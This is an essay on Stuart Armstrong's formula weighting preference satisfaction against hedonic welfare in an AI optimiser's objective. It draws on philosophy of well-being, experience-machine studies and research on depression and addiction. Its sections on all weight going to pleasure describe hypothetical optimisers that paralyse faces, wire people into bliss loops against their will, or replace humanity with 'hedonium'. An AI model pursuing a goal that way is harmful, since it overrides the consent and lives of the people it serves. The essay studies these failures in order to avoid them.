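# Weighting preference satisfaction against hedonic welfare in an optimiser's objective

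## The weighted objective and its two terms

An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions or outcomes that score highest on a stated objective. If the objective is meant to serve human beings, whoever writes it has to decide what makes a life go well. Two long-competing answers are that a life goes well when it feels good to the person living it, and that it goes well when that person gets what he or she wants. Either answer is troubling as a powerful optimiser's only objective, because maximising good feeling could leave everyone content in a world where nobody's wishes count for anything, and maximising the satisfaction of wants could give people everything they choose and leave them miserable.

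The obvious thing to try is a mixture. In August 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, wrote the mixture down in one line:

U(q) = q·Up + (1−q)·Uh

Up and Uh are utility functions, which give every possible outcome a number. Up is higher the more closely the world matches what a person prefers. Uh is higher the more pleasure the person has. The weight q is the share of the objective that goes to preferences, from 0 (only pleasure) to 1 (only preferences).

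Armstrong thought that if an AI maximised U(q) with q at 5%, people would generally be happy, and the AI would follow their preferences wherever this did not make them unhappy. At 95%, they would achieve any preference that did not cause them huge amounts of misery. He granted that these outcomes would be very different over the whole future of the universe, but held that neither is really *bad* and neither resembles the catastrophe one would expect from maximising a random utility function. He worried more about the ends of the range. He called pushing q towards 0 "a clear disaster", because people would be happy but the AI would respect none of their preferences, and they would no longer matter as agents. Pushing q towards 1 only "might be" a disaster, since people could end up always miserable while the AI follows their preferences to the letter.

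The weight q sets the rate at which the optimiser trades pleasure for preference satisfaction. It will give up pleasure whenever q times the gain in preference satisfaction exceeds (1−q) times the loss of pleasure. At q = 5%, the gain must be more than 19 times the loss; at 95%, it need only be more than a nineteenth of the loss. At exactly 0, no gain in preference satisfaction counts, even one that requires no loss of pleasure, so the optimiser has no reason to choose a pleasant world in which people get their way over an equally pleasant one in which they do not. Any positive weight, however small, makes it prefer the world in which they do. It is harder to say where between 0 and 5% the disaster begins, and Armstrong had no sharp answer.

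One reason for his caution about the upper end is that people want to feel good, among other things, so Up already includes some concern for pleasure. Uh includes no comparable concern for preferences, because although people enjoy getting their way, an optimiser can produce that enjoyment without satisfying their preferences. At q = 1, then, a person's own wish to avoid misery is at least one safeguard against it, but Armstrong worried that this wish may be missing or too weak in some circumstances. How likely that is depends heavily on how one defines a preference.

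The debate over whether to prioritise happiness or wants predates its application to AI. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, calls it a classic debate among utilitarians (people who think we should bring about the most well-being overall). He reports strong intuitions on both sides and explores a hybrid that gives extra weight to the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and suffering. He tentatively leans towards idealised preferences.

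### Hedonic welfare

The view behind Uh is hedonism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, a hedonist holds that well-being, or what is ultimately good *for* a person, consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, everything else is good only as a means. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a friendship and a university degree, which hedonists think benefit someone because they increase her pleasure or decrease her pain.

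To get a number out of this one starts with the moment. Suppose h(t) measures how good or bad a person feels at time t, positive for pleasure and negative for suffering. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, thought that the value of an experience depends mainly on its intensity and its duration, which amounts to adding up h(t) over the whole life:

Uh = ∫ h(t) dt

By this measure, an hour of toothache at −4 cancels two hours of mild contentment at +2, and a life with enough agony has a negative total.

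The sum is the simplest rule, but there are others. John Stuart Mill added a third property, quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of basic animal pleasure. Some philosophers think order matters too, so a life that starts badly and improves may be better than one that gets worse, even if the totals are equal. Psychologists have proposed a "U-index", which measures the average time a person spends in an unpleasant state and ignores how happy they are the rest of the time. Any of these could serve as Uh in Armstrong's formula, but they would give different optima. An AI that minimises the U-index would stop once everyone felt neutral, while one that maximises Bentham's sum would keep seeking stronger pleasures.

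Pleasure is also hard to define, because eating a hamburger and playing water polo do not obviously share a common feeling of pleasantness. One solution is to call an experience a pleasure if the person having it wants it to continue. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, hedonism becomes hard to distinguish from the preference view. In a weighted objective, Uh would become the part of Up that covers wants about one's own present experience, and q would only weigh some of a person's wants against others. If the formula is to mix two different things, Uh has to track how experience feels, regardless of what the person wants.

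Surveys of "happiness" often measure life satisfaction, which is a person's judgement of her own life. A nurse in a war zone may feel wretched most days and still judge that her life is going as she wants it to. Someone who is usually cheerful may also judge that he has wasted his life in idleness. Because this judgement compares a person's life with what they want from it, life satisfaction is much closer to Up than to Uh.

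### Preference satisfaction

Up assumes that a person is better off to the extent that what she wants comes about, a view philosophers usually call a desire theory. What people want mostly concerns the world outside their own minds. For example, a father wants his daughter to return safely from a voyage, but she drowns, and a kind relative forges letters from her for the rest of his life. His days feel exactly as they would have if she had lived, so Uh is unaffected, but Up falls when she drowns and stays lower.

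Economists gave this view much of its standing. Pleasure is hard to measure, and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed. So economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, inferred those preferences from people's choices, and built utility functions from the rankings. Much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, adopted this approach. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the approach "preferentist" and criticises it. One preferentist thesis is that an AI aligned to a single human should act to maximise the satisfaction of that human's preferences. In Armstrong's notation, this is q = 1.

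The effect of the preference term depends on which preferences it counts. Consider a man who gambles online every night. His *choices* favour more gambling. So does his *felt desire*, a craving that pulls at his attention whether or not he gives in to it, and that can outlast any pleasure the gambling once gave him. But if asked, he says he would be better off if he quit, which is his *considered judgement*. If he understood the odds perfectly and had a calm month to think, he might want something else, such as a weekly card game with friends. Philosophers call this last kind *idealised* or informed preferences. An optimiser with all its weight on preferences would keep the casino open for him on the first two readings, block it on the third, and help him find people to play cards with on the fourth.

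Choices are the easiest to observe, and they still dominate in practice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the standard methods of training AI on feedback back to the economists' theory of revealed preference. Choices are also the hardest to defend as a measure of what is good for a person. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes three problems. Any given behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions, so choices alone do not establish what the person wanted. Nor do they show what people want in emergencies and other situations they rarely face. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future too steeply.

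How far the two terms can diverge depends partly on what a desire is. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) contrast two accounts. On the more popular one, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, which requires no feeling. On the hedonic account, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its *seeming* to be so. Up and Uh can vary fully independently on the first account. The second ties every desire to a possible pleasure, but the terms remain distinct because a convincing illusion would provide that pleasure just as well without satisfying the desire.

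Philosophers arrived at the idealised reading through a series of counterexamples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes through in order. The simplest theory counts whatever a person desires right now, so it would count in favour of an angry boy shooting himself if he wants to pull the trigger after his mother bans him from a nightclub. The next theory adds up satisfied desires over a whole life. Derek Parfit's counterexample is a drug, free and in unlimited supply, that produces a very strong desire for another dose each morning. Taking the dose gives no pleasure, but going without causes quite severe suffering. Forty years on the drug would supply more than 14,000 satisfied desires, which hardly seems a reason to start. A "global" theory therefore gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, including the desire not to be an addict. But it still has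 trouble with a monk, raised in a monastery from early childhood, who turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either. The idealised theory therefore counts what a person would want if fully informed.

Even this does not guarantee a good life. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some people will accept that counting grass is then the best life for her. Gabriel, citing David Hume, makes the general point that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end, including self-harm. Those who find these implications intolerable often turn to objective list theories, on which things like knowledge and friendship benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Armstrong's formula has no term for such goods, so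 it counts them only to the extent that people desire or enjoy them.

### The conditions Armstrong attached

Armstrong defined Up only as the function that "somehow" expresses a person's preferences. A reader asked in what sense preferences are a person's own if satisfying them would be a disaster. Armstrong replied, and added in a footnote, that he had in mind a rather naive view on which anything a person chooses or agrees to is fine. On that view, a depressed person who is miserable but unwilling to change counts as a success. The warning about q near 1 therefore concerns choices and consent. It applies to idealised preferences only if fully informed people who think clearly would still want lives that make them miserable, and Armstrong did not argue for that.

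A second footnote rules out the happy case in which nothing has to give. Suppose there were a pill that made people blissful and left them able to pursue everything they cared about. A single outcome would then top both scores, every weight strictly between 0 and 1 would select it, and q would not matter. Armstrong set this aside in order to look at true trade-offs. (The pill is less of an escape than it looks. Plenty of people would prefer not to owe their happiness to a pill, and for them taking it already costs something in Up.)

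He wrote the formula to illustrate the word "adequate" in a much larger research agenda that he was publishing in drafts at the time, not as a blueprint for an AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast page, describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring goals from behaviour. The AI does most of the inferring, and humans supply the assumptions it needs to infer correctly.

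The raw material of the agenda is what Armstrong calls partial preferences: comparisons that a person makes in her own mental model, along one dimension, with everything else held fixed. "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" is one of his examples. The procedure extends each comparison to cover all possible worlds, puts the results on a common footing, weights them by how strongly the person holds them, and adds them up. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, then raise or lower the weights. (The agenda writes UH for the finished product, H being the human. This is not the hedonic Uh of the formula, and it is not the naive Up either, since the procedure filters out wants that rest on false beliefs.)

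Armstrong thought human preferences were too underdefined and contradictory to contain a true utility function, so the best one could do was construct one. Every step of the construction involves choices that nobody knows how to make uniquely right. If small differences in these choices led to disaster, the agenda would be hopeless. He therefore needed many different constructions to give acceptable results, and he used the mixture of pleasure and preference as a small model of how they could. He called an outcome *adequate* if it avoids disaster and is clearly better than maximising a random goal, even if it is far from the best available. People would have views about the exact value of q, but he wrote that few of them would risk the survival of the universe to shift it within the middle range. People began disputing almost at once whether "adequate" sets the bar too low.

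### What a weight presupposes

In the example, "5%" and "95%" are not definite quantities until someone specifies some things the formula leaves out. The example is persuasive partly because they sound definite.

The weighted objective needs a common scale for its two terms. Doubling every number in Up, the preference term, leaves the preferences it describes unchanged but doubles their influence relative to pleasure. A weight of 5% therefore means nothing without a rule for matching a unit of one term to a unit of the other.

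It also needs a known trade-off. The optimiser can only pick from the possible outcomes, and q only determines which of them scores highest. In describing life at 5% and at 95%, Armstrong assumes that the possible outcomes include comfortable compromises. They may, but that is a claim about people and the world, which the formula can't confirm.

The weighted objective also needs to hold the person fixed, because both terms score the world by someone's feelings and wants, and a capable optimiser can change that person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences are partly constructed through people's interactions with AI systems, and that an objective defined by satisfying expressed preferences does not distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want. Armstrong's agenda addresses this by tying the synthesis to the preferences a person has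 at or around a particular time, and by removing the AI's incentive to influence what it learns. The one-line formula doesn't specify a time, so U(q) would record the same gain whether an AI raised Up by giving people what they want or by teaching them to want what they already have.

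## All the weight on pleasure

At q = 0 the preference term drops out of Armstrong's formula and the optimiser maximises Uh alone. A weak optimiser would act much like a good health service, but a strong one would go beyond improving people's circumstances to altering their brains and then, on one reading of Uh, to replacing people with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

### From better circumstances to better matter

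Suppose first that the AI can change only people's circumstances. Much of what makes people miserable, such as chronic pain, debt and loneliness, is also what they most want to escape, so the AI would mostly do things they would have asked for anyway. It might even make them freer. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, grants that a little more freedom can make a person a little happier, so a weak happiness optimiser might well increase people's freedom. A powerful one would not have to, because it may have other ways to make them just as happy.

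Even at this stage, the optimiser would override some preferences. It would give the father whose daughter drowned his forged letters as a matter of policy. It would tell a cheerful lie to a patient who wants to know her prognosis if the truth would upset her more than it helped her, and it would honour the wishes of the dead only as far as doing so comforted the living. In each case people feel at least as good as they otherwise would, so Uh does not fall.

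Rearranging the world is a slow way to produce pleasure, though. A promotion pleases someone only through its effect on her brain, and a strong optimiser can produce that effect directly, which is called wireheading. Programmers might hope to rule this out by defining happiness carefully, but that is hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programming languages have no term for "happiness", so a definition must ultimately be written in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers. A visible sign of happiness is easier to specify. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky recalls an early proposal to train AIs on pictures of smiling faces so that the mature versions would value happiness.

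Bostrom's examples, as summarised by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, show how that goes wrong. An AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres and leaves them on a permanent "bliss loop". Bostrom calls this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*, in which the AI satisfies its goal in a way contrary to its programmers' intentions.

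A paralysed grin is not happiness, so programmers who get one have defined happiness wrongly. But the optimiser would use the electrodes even if Uh measured exactly the felt pleasure it is supposed to measure. That outcome is perverse only if the programmers wanted something besides pleasure, in which case they should not have set q to 0.

Nearly every preference about the world goes at this stage, since a woman on a bliss loop is not raising her children or finishing her novel. Her wish not to be wired up goes too. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), the blogger Jeff Kaufman imagined that brain stimulation had become a normal thing to do at thirty, after fifteen years of saving up for it, and that a few holdouts refused. If happiness is what matters, he reasoned, their refusal hardly counts, because the harm of forcing it on them would be much less than the benefit of being really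 happy for the rest of their lives. Bentham's sum shows how lopsided the comparison is. If a holdout spends the week before the operation in terror at −10 and the next forty years in bliss at +10, the terror cancels one week out of roughly 2,000. Uh includes her fear, but it has no entry for the fact that she said no. (She may well say yes afterwards, once she has tasted it.)

A human being on a bliss loop is still an inefficient way to produce pleasure, because she needs food and shelter, and most of her brain has other functions. Bostrom describes an AI with hedonism as its final goal that instead tiles the universe with "hedonium", matter organised in the best configuration for generating pleasurable experience. The AI builds computers that run digital minds in states of euphoria, and it leaves out every faculty that pleasure does not require. It might simulate only reward circuitry, without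 memory, sensory perception, executive function or language. It might also look up the results of common computations in a table instead of rerunning them, or have many minds share most of their machinery.

Simple arithmetic drives this last step. Let each kind of matter i yield pᵢ units of pleasure per unit of resource, and let the optimiser divide a fixed stock R among the kinds:

maximise Σ pᵢrᵢ, subject to Σ rᵢ = R

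Moving a unit of resource from a kind with a lower p to one with a higher p always raises the total, so all the resources end up in the single most productive kind. If a unit of resource yields 10 units of pleasure in a wired-up person and 1,000 in a stripped-down circuit, each unit used on people lowers the total by 990. People survive only if nothing else produces more pleasure from the same resources, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had produced the optimum. The preferences lost now include the wish to go on living. Uh loses the pleasure those people would have had but gains much more from the circuits that replace them, which have no language or memory and so cannot mind.

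This step needs Uh to count pleasure wherever it occurs. Armstrong's Uh was narrower: it expressed the pleasure of the person concerned. Someone who no longer exists has no pleasure, so on his definition the AI would keep people alive and wired up for as long as it could, and his picture of q = 0 fits the bliss loop better than it fits hedonium. Hedonism as a theory of what is good *for* a person does not recommend replacing her either. That takes the further utilitarian claim that the total should be as large as possible, whoever or whatever feels it. (The narrower definition is not entirely reassuring. The AI would still have a reason to remove any faculty that got in the way of her pleasure, and at some point it becomes unclear whether she is still there.)

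In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky objected to putting all the weight on pleasure. When he thinks about where to steer the future, he cares whether people reached their happiness by their own efforts, and he would judge the outcome differently if someone had secretly controlled them, even if nobody ever found out. He once told a futurist, who expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery, that he would make sure never to take them. These are reports of his own values, and a hedonist can reply that he is mistaken about what would be good for him. Showing that pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people takes an argument, and the best-known one dates from 1974.

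### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine a device that could give them any experience they liked. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached. You would not know you were in the tank. Would you plug in for life? Laid out in steps, the argument against hedonism goes like this:

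1. If hedonism is true, only how a life feels from the inside makes it better or worse for the person living it.
2. Life in the machine would feel better than the life one would otherwise lead.
3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine is better for that person.
4. Most people, thinking only of their own good, judge that it is not better.
5. The best explanation of their judgement is that something besides feeling makes a life go well.
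6. So hedonism is probably false.

Nozick tried to protect the second and fourth steps by stipulating that the machine works and that other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay behind to look after them. He also held that a few moments of distress beforehand should not weigh against a lifetime of bliss. He thought people would still refuse, for three reasons: they want to do things, not just experience doing them; they want to be a certain sort of person; and they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. In 1989 he added that parents would not wish their children a very satisfying life that rested on deceptions the children never detected, such as an unfaithful partner and friends who snickered at their art.

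The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* warns against inferring that reality is valuable directly from the fact that most people value it. Most people also value wealth, but someone who doesn't is not necessarily making a mistake. The inference works only if no other explanation of the refusals is better.

Nozick's own reading of the argument does not support moving weight from Uh to Up. He denied that the machine's defect is its failure to give people whatever they desire. He wrote that contact with reality matters whether or not anyone desires it, and that people desire it because it matters. Neither term of Armstrong's formula counts contact with reality as good regardless of desire. Up would keep someone out of the machine if she wanted to stay out, but would put her in if she wanted to go in, as some people do.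 Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) accordingly questions the conventional view that the thought experiment refutes hedonism and leaves desire theories unaffected.

### Testing the refusals

For about thirty-five years, philosophers mostly took the fourth step for granted and relied on their own reactions for the fifth. Felipe De Brigard then reversed the question, asking whether people would leave an experience machine rather than enter one. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a man comes to apologise for a mistake. He says your entire life so far has been a program in an experience machine and asks whether you would like him to unplug you.

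De Brigard put versions of this to groups of around 24 students and published the results in 2010. One group learned that in reality they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, and another that they were multimillionaires in Monaco. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gives the results as 87% for staying in the machine when the alternative was prison and 50% when it was Monaco. In a version that said only that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59% stayed. If people refused Nozick's offer because they prize reality, far more of them should have wanted to get back to it. De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. (In a 2025 chapter with the blunt title *Reality Doesn't Matter*, he also mentions risk aversion.)

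His design reverses the bias instead of removing it, because it makes the machine the status quo. Dan Weijers set out to neutralise the bias. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original scenario, 66 (84%) preferred reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted Nozick's stipulations, such as doubting that it would work.

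Weijers's most careful scenario concerned a stranger called Boris, who has just discovered that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and will not remember choosing. Weijers asked 77 students what the best thing for Boris to do for himself was, and about 55% chose the machine.

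Status quo bias accounts for only part of the move from 16% to 55%. Weijers (2019) broke the difference down in *There's No Place Like Home*, the slides for a later talk. Removing distracting details from Nozick's wording accounted for 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and giving the stranger a life already divided between machine and reality for another 12. Only the last change targets the status quo alone, though choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too. After all three changes, 45% still thought the real life better for Boris, who would enjoy it much less and never know the difference. A convinced hedonist would have to choose the machine. Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

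Rowland thought the 55% might include many people who were not hedonists. Someone can believe that reality is good for a person but that pleasure matters more, which would explain why De Brigard's students were so much more willing to leave for Monaco than for prison. To distinguish these people from hedonists, Rowland rewrote the Boris story so that both lives were equally long and equally happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three of them chose reality. Of the other eight, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine was safer or more pleasant.

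The objection to this experiment is that participants could choose reality without giving up any pleasure. Nobody should be completely certain of hedonism, so even someone who thinks it very likely true has a reason to choose the real life when they lose no pleasure by it. The form also had no box for "it makes no difference", though only one of the 73 wrote that they would have ticked it. So the result is good evidence that people give reality *some* weight, but no evidence of how much. Weijers's students, who had to give up pleasure to get reality, split almost evenly.

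Other changes to the scenario shift acceptance rates just as much. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when they offered a pill instead of a machine. This is weaker evidence for hedonism than it appears, because someone who takes the pill still perceives the world as it is and merely feels much better about it. The pill tests more whether feelings ought to suit the circumstances than whether reality matters. In the later work, Weijers offered a cleaned-up version of the machine to 140 American adults, and 42% accepted. When he told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% accepted. Apparently, much of people's attachment to reality is attachment to other people. Basil Smith, who criticised De Brigard's experiments in 2011, regarded this as a sensible reluctance to give up things of value and saw no need to call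 it a bias.

Trained philosophers are not much help in settling the matter. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) tested whether they are immune to the distortions that affect everyone else and found that they are not. According to the encyclopedia, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39% of the laypeople.

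Of these experiments, a study by Inglis (2021) at a Chinese university came closest to the world at q = 0. In her scenario, every sentient being is attached to a machine that provides no virtual novels or friends, only a constant high like that of heroin. Only 5.3% of participants said this was a good future that we should want to achieve. But the question was partly a moral one about everybody, not just about what is good for each person, and some participants may have pictured the bliss as boring or squalid, though by stipulation it is neither.

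### What hedonists can say

Hedonists start from the persuasive principle that what never affects your consciousness cannot be good or bad *for you*. Anyone who thinks the forged letters harm the father has to believe that something can harm him without ever affecting his consciousness. The daughter's death is terrible, but a hedonist can attribute this to the years she lost and the grief of those who know.

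Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, posed the hardest case for hedonism. One life contains a great novel, important scientific discoveries, courage and love. A second feels exactly the same but takes place inside a machine. If hedonism is true, the two lives are equally good for the person who lives them, which most people can't believe. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) answered that this reaction is partly moral. The first life benefits other people and the second doesn't, and people mistake this for the first being better for the person who lives it. Evolution could also explain the reaction. Creatures who wanted real food and real allies would have left more descendants than creatures content with the feeling of having them, so people would probably resist the machine whether or not it was bad for them.

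Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* goes further, arguing that the refusals are themselves products of the pursuit of pleasure, because pleasure shapes every desire people form, including the desire to stay in reality. The strong form of this claim is hard to believe. People who refuse the machine appear to be turning down the more pleasant option, and to maintain that they are really pursuing pleasure, one has to attribute to them unconscious desires for which there is little evidence. The weaker claim that the unpleasant *thought* of the tank puts some people off is plausible enough.

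Bramble offered a different reply, that hedonists need not plug into Nozick's experience machine. The machine might not supply the full pleasures of love and friendship, and the loss of memory it requires might end the person's existence and put another consciousness in her place. Both points contradict Nozick's stipulations that the machine works and the user survives, but those stipulations don't apply to an actual optimiser. If it removes memory and language to make room for pleasure, a hedonist who cares about the good of particular people can object that those people no longer exist to enjoy it.

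These debunking explanations fit some cases better than others. The moral one suits the novelist, whose readers benefit, better than the father, who gives the world nothing extra by having a living daughter instead of a bundle of letters. The evolutionary one would also cast doubt on the value of pleasure, because natural selection also explains why people care so much about pleasure and pain. The principle about consciousness depends on what "matters to someone" means. An event can matter to a man because he feels it or because he cares about it, and the father cares whether his daughter is alive. Nozick made the same point about deceived people, who want things to be so and not merely to take pleasure in them. The hedonist needs "matters" to mean that the person feels the event, and anyone who doubts hedonism will insist that caring about it is enough.

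### Is it a clear disaster?

Whether Armstrong was right to call q = 0 a clear disaster depends on one's theory of well-being. If hedonism is right, a bliss loop is about the best thing that could happen to anyone. On a desire theory, it is very bad for people who still want other things once the electrodes are in place. On an objective list theory, they have lost knowledge, friendship and most other things on the list. To call q = 0 a disaster, one has to reject hedonism or hold that agency matters for some reason other than welfare.

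In the discussion under *very different very adequate outcomes*, the post in which he published the formula, Armstrong defended himself by appealing to preferences, broadly defined to include the liking for pleasure. He wrote that people have many such preferences and that maximising one tends to push the others to extreme values. He allowed that an extreme might be "correct" under some formal system, but said that accepting the system would mean rejecting the actual preferences of people today. He did not see why anyone should follow it even if it were correct. He conceded that his argument was hand-wavy. It also assumes that people's preferences should settle the question, which a hedonist denies.

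A better argument for avoiding q = 0 exactly is that nobody should be certain of hedonism, and a minute weight on preferences would sacrifice almost no pleasure, since it would do little more than break ties between equally pleasant worlds. Even a hedonist can accept this argument. But like the free offer in Rowland's experiment, it gives a hedonist no reason to give up a substantial amount of pleasure for anything else.

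Armstrong's main objection to the q = 0 world was that an optimiser with no weight on preferences would wire up the willing and the unwilling alike. It would ask permission only if being asked was pleasant. None of the experiments tested reactions to this, because their participants were choosing, for themselves or for Boris, or judging a future from outside. Kaufman's holdouts isolate the issue of consent better than the experience machine does, because the pleasure is the same whether they consent or not. Kaufman found forcing them repellent, and briefly wondered whether preferences were what mattered. Then he thought of a small child pointing at a hot coal in a fire and insisting that she wants it. In the end he judged that happiness came closer to the truth than preferences did, and that where it clashed with his intuitions, the intuitions might be wrong.

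## All the weight on preferences

At q = 1 the optimiser maximises Up alone. A child who insists she wants a hot coal is an easy case for this objective, because she doesn't know it will burn her and stops wanting it once she feels the heat. The hard cases are people who know how their lives feel and still choose, crave or defend them.

Without Uh, misery counts against an outcome only to the extent that someone wants to avoid it. Suppose Up adds up the strengths of a person's satisfied wants, and her wish not to feel terrible has strength w. If satisfying other wants whose combined strength is more than w requires her to feel terrible, the optimiser will make her feel terrible. It may also do so when w is large, if its method of detecting preferences misses this wish. Either way, she is miserable while her preferences appear to be satisfied as fully as possible.

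### Choosing to stay sad

Armstrong's example was depression. A depressed man might turn down a walk, then a dinner invitation, then a doctor's appointment. On the naive preference view, an optimiser should respect all three choices. It would leave him miserable because it infers his preferences from his choices and consent, even though he may not think he is better off this way.

Depressed people sometimes choose things that keep them sad. In *Sad as a Matter of Choice?*, Millgram, Joormann and colleagues (2015) showed sad, happy and neutral images to 61 students, about half of them clinically depressed. After each image, the students chose whether to see it again or see a black screen. On average, the depressed students chose to see 5.4 of the ten sad images again, and the others 3.6. In a second experiment, 65 students heard extracts from six pieces of music and picked one to hear in full.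 Among the depressed students, 62% chose sad music, compared with 24% of the others. In a third experiment, students learned to strengthen or weaken their reaction to an image by thinking about it differently. The depressed students were as good at this as the others, but more likely to use it in ways that would preserve or deepen their sadness.

But when the experimenters asked the first group how much they generally wanted to feel each emotion, on a scale from 1 to 7, the depressed students rated happiness 6.4 and sadness 2.1. They also chose to see nearly all the happy images again. An optimiser guided by the music such people picked might play them Barber's *Adagio for Strings*, while one guided by how they said they wanted to feel would play something more cheerful.

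Later work disputes what the choices mean. In *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, Arens and Stangier (2020) repeated the music experiment with 50 patients from a Frankfurt clinic, whose average age was 41, and 50 people without depression. Again, more of the depressed group chose sad music (51% against 32%). The participants then rated whether they had chosen the clip because it made them feel good and whether they had chosen it because it made them feel like themselves. Among those who had chosen sad music, the patients leaned towards feeling like themselves and the others towards feeling good. Arens and Stangier infer that depressed people may seek out sadness because it confirms their self-image. But this comparison covers at most about forty people, who were offered only two reasons.

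Other evidence suggests that the music helps. In an earlier study that Arens and Stangier cite, most of the depressed young women said in their own words that sad music calmed them. *Music Use for Mood Regulation* describes interviews with seven young people who had tendencies to depression. Six used music that matched their mood, often to make a bad feeling easier to bear. One said they were still tired and sad afterwards, "but it's less heavy".

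If sad music calms people, they choose it to feel better, and Up and Uh do not conflict. If it lets them feel like themselves, they are giving up a better mood for something else they care about, which is closer to what Armstrong had in mind. Even then, they only chose a piece of music about two and a half minutes long. Nobody offered them a cure, which they would presumably have taken, since they rated their wish for happiness at 6.4 out of 7. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that choices can understate how much a depressed person wants to feel better, but weak evidence that many depressed people would refuse to recover.

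### Wanting without liking

An addict's choices can also keep him miserable, but they are driven by craving. The gambler from earlier may feel a powerful urge to place the next bet without expecting to enjoy it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that this is possible because the brain produces wanting and liking by different mechanisms. On their theory, repeated drug use makes vulnerable people's dopamine systems over-react to anything associated with the drug, which increases wanting without changing liking.

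Testing this requires a measure of liking that doesn't depend on what an animal will work for. Rats provide one, because they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Experimenters destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two reward-related regions of rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward voluntarily, but they licked their lips as usual when someone put sugar solution in their mouths. They could still learn to dislike a sweet taste. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no sign of liking it more.

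Evidence from humans also suggests that wanting a reward is separate from liking it. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and patients who had become apathetic about rewards still gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. Some newer Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or binge on food. Other patients take far more of their medication than their doctors prescribed, but they don't necessarily like it any more than other patients do. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

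Robinson and Berridge put this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from wanting in the ordinary sense. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that ordinary wanting is a thought with a goal that one can state, while "wanting" is an urge triggered by reminders of a reward. An addict can therefore want to quit while "wanting" the drug. An optimiser that measures his preferences by the strength of his felt desires will give him the drug.

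Looking at the addict's choices instead would not help much. Robinson and Berridge compare addiction to starvation. A starving person may resist food several times, but few people could resist it every time. This kind of compulsion distorts choice but doesn't bypass it, so an addict who refuses the drug ten times and then gives in has still chosen it. On the naive preference view, he has also agreed to it.

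The result also depends on when the optimiser measures preferences. Suppose a drug user has a craving of strength 9 for two hours a day and a wish to quit of strength 2 throughout his sixteen waking hours. Summed over the day, the wish to quit outweighs the craving by 32 to 18. If the optimiser measures only at the moment he walks past his dealer, the craving outweighs the wish to quit by 9 to 2.

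There is strong evidence that wanting and liking are separate, but it doesn't follow that addicts stop enjoying their drugs. Robinson and Berridge themselves see little evidence that people usually enjoy a drug less as they become addicted to it. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more but liked it as much as before. A rival theory holds that addicts take drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal, so each dose makes them feel better than they would without it. Robinson and Berridge reply that many people relapse months after their withdrawal symptoms have gone. On either theory, an addict's misery may come more from losing his job and marriage because of the drug than from enjoying the drug less.

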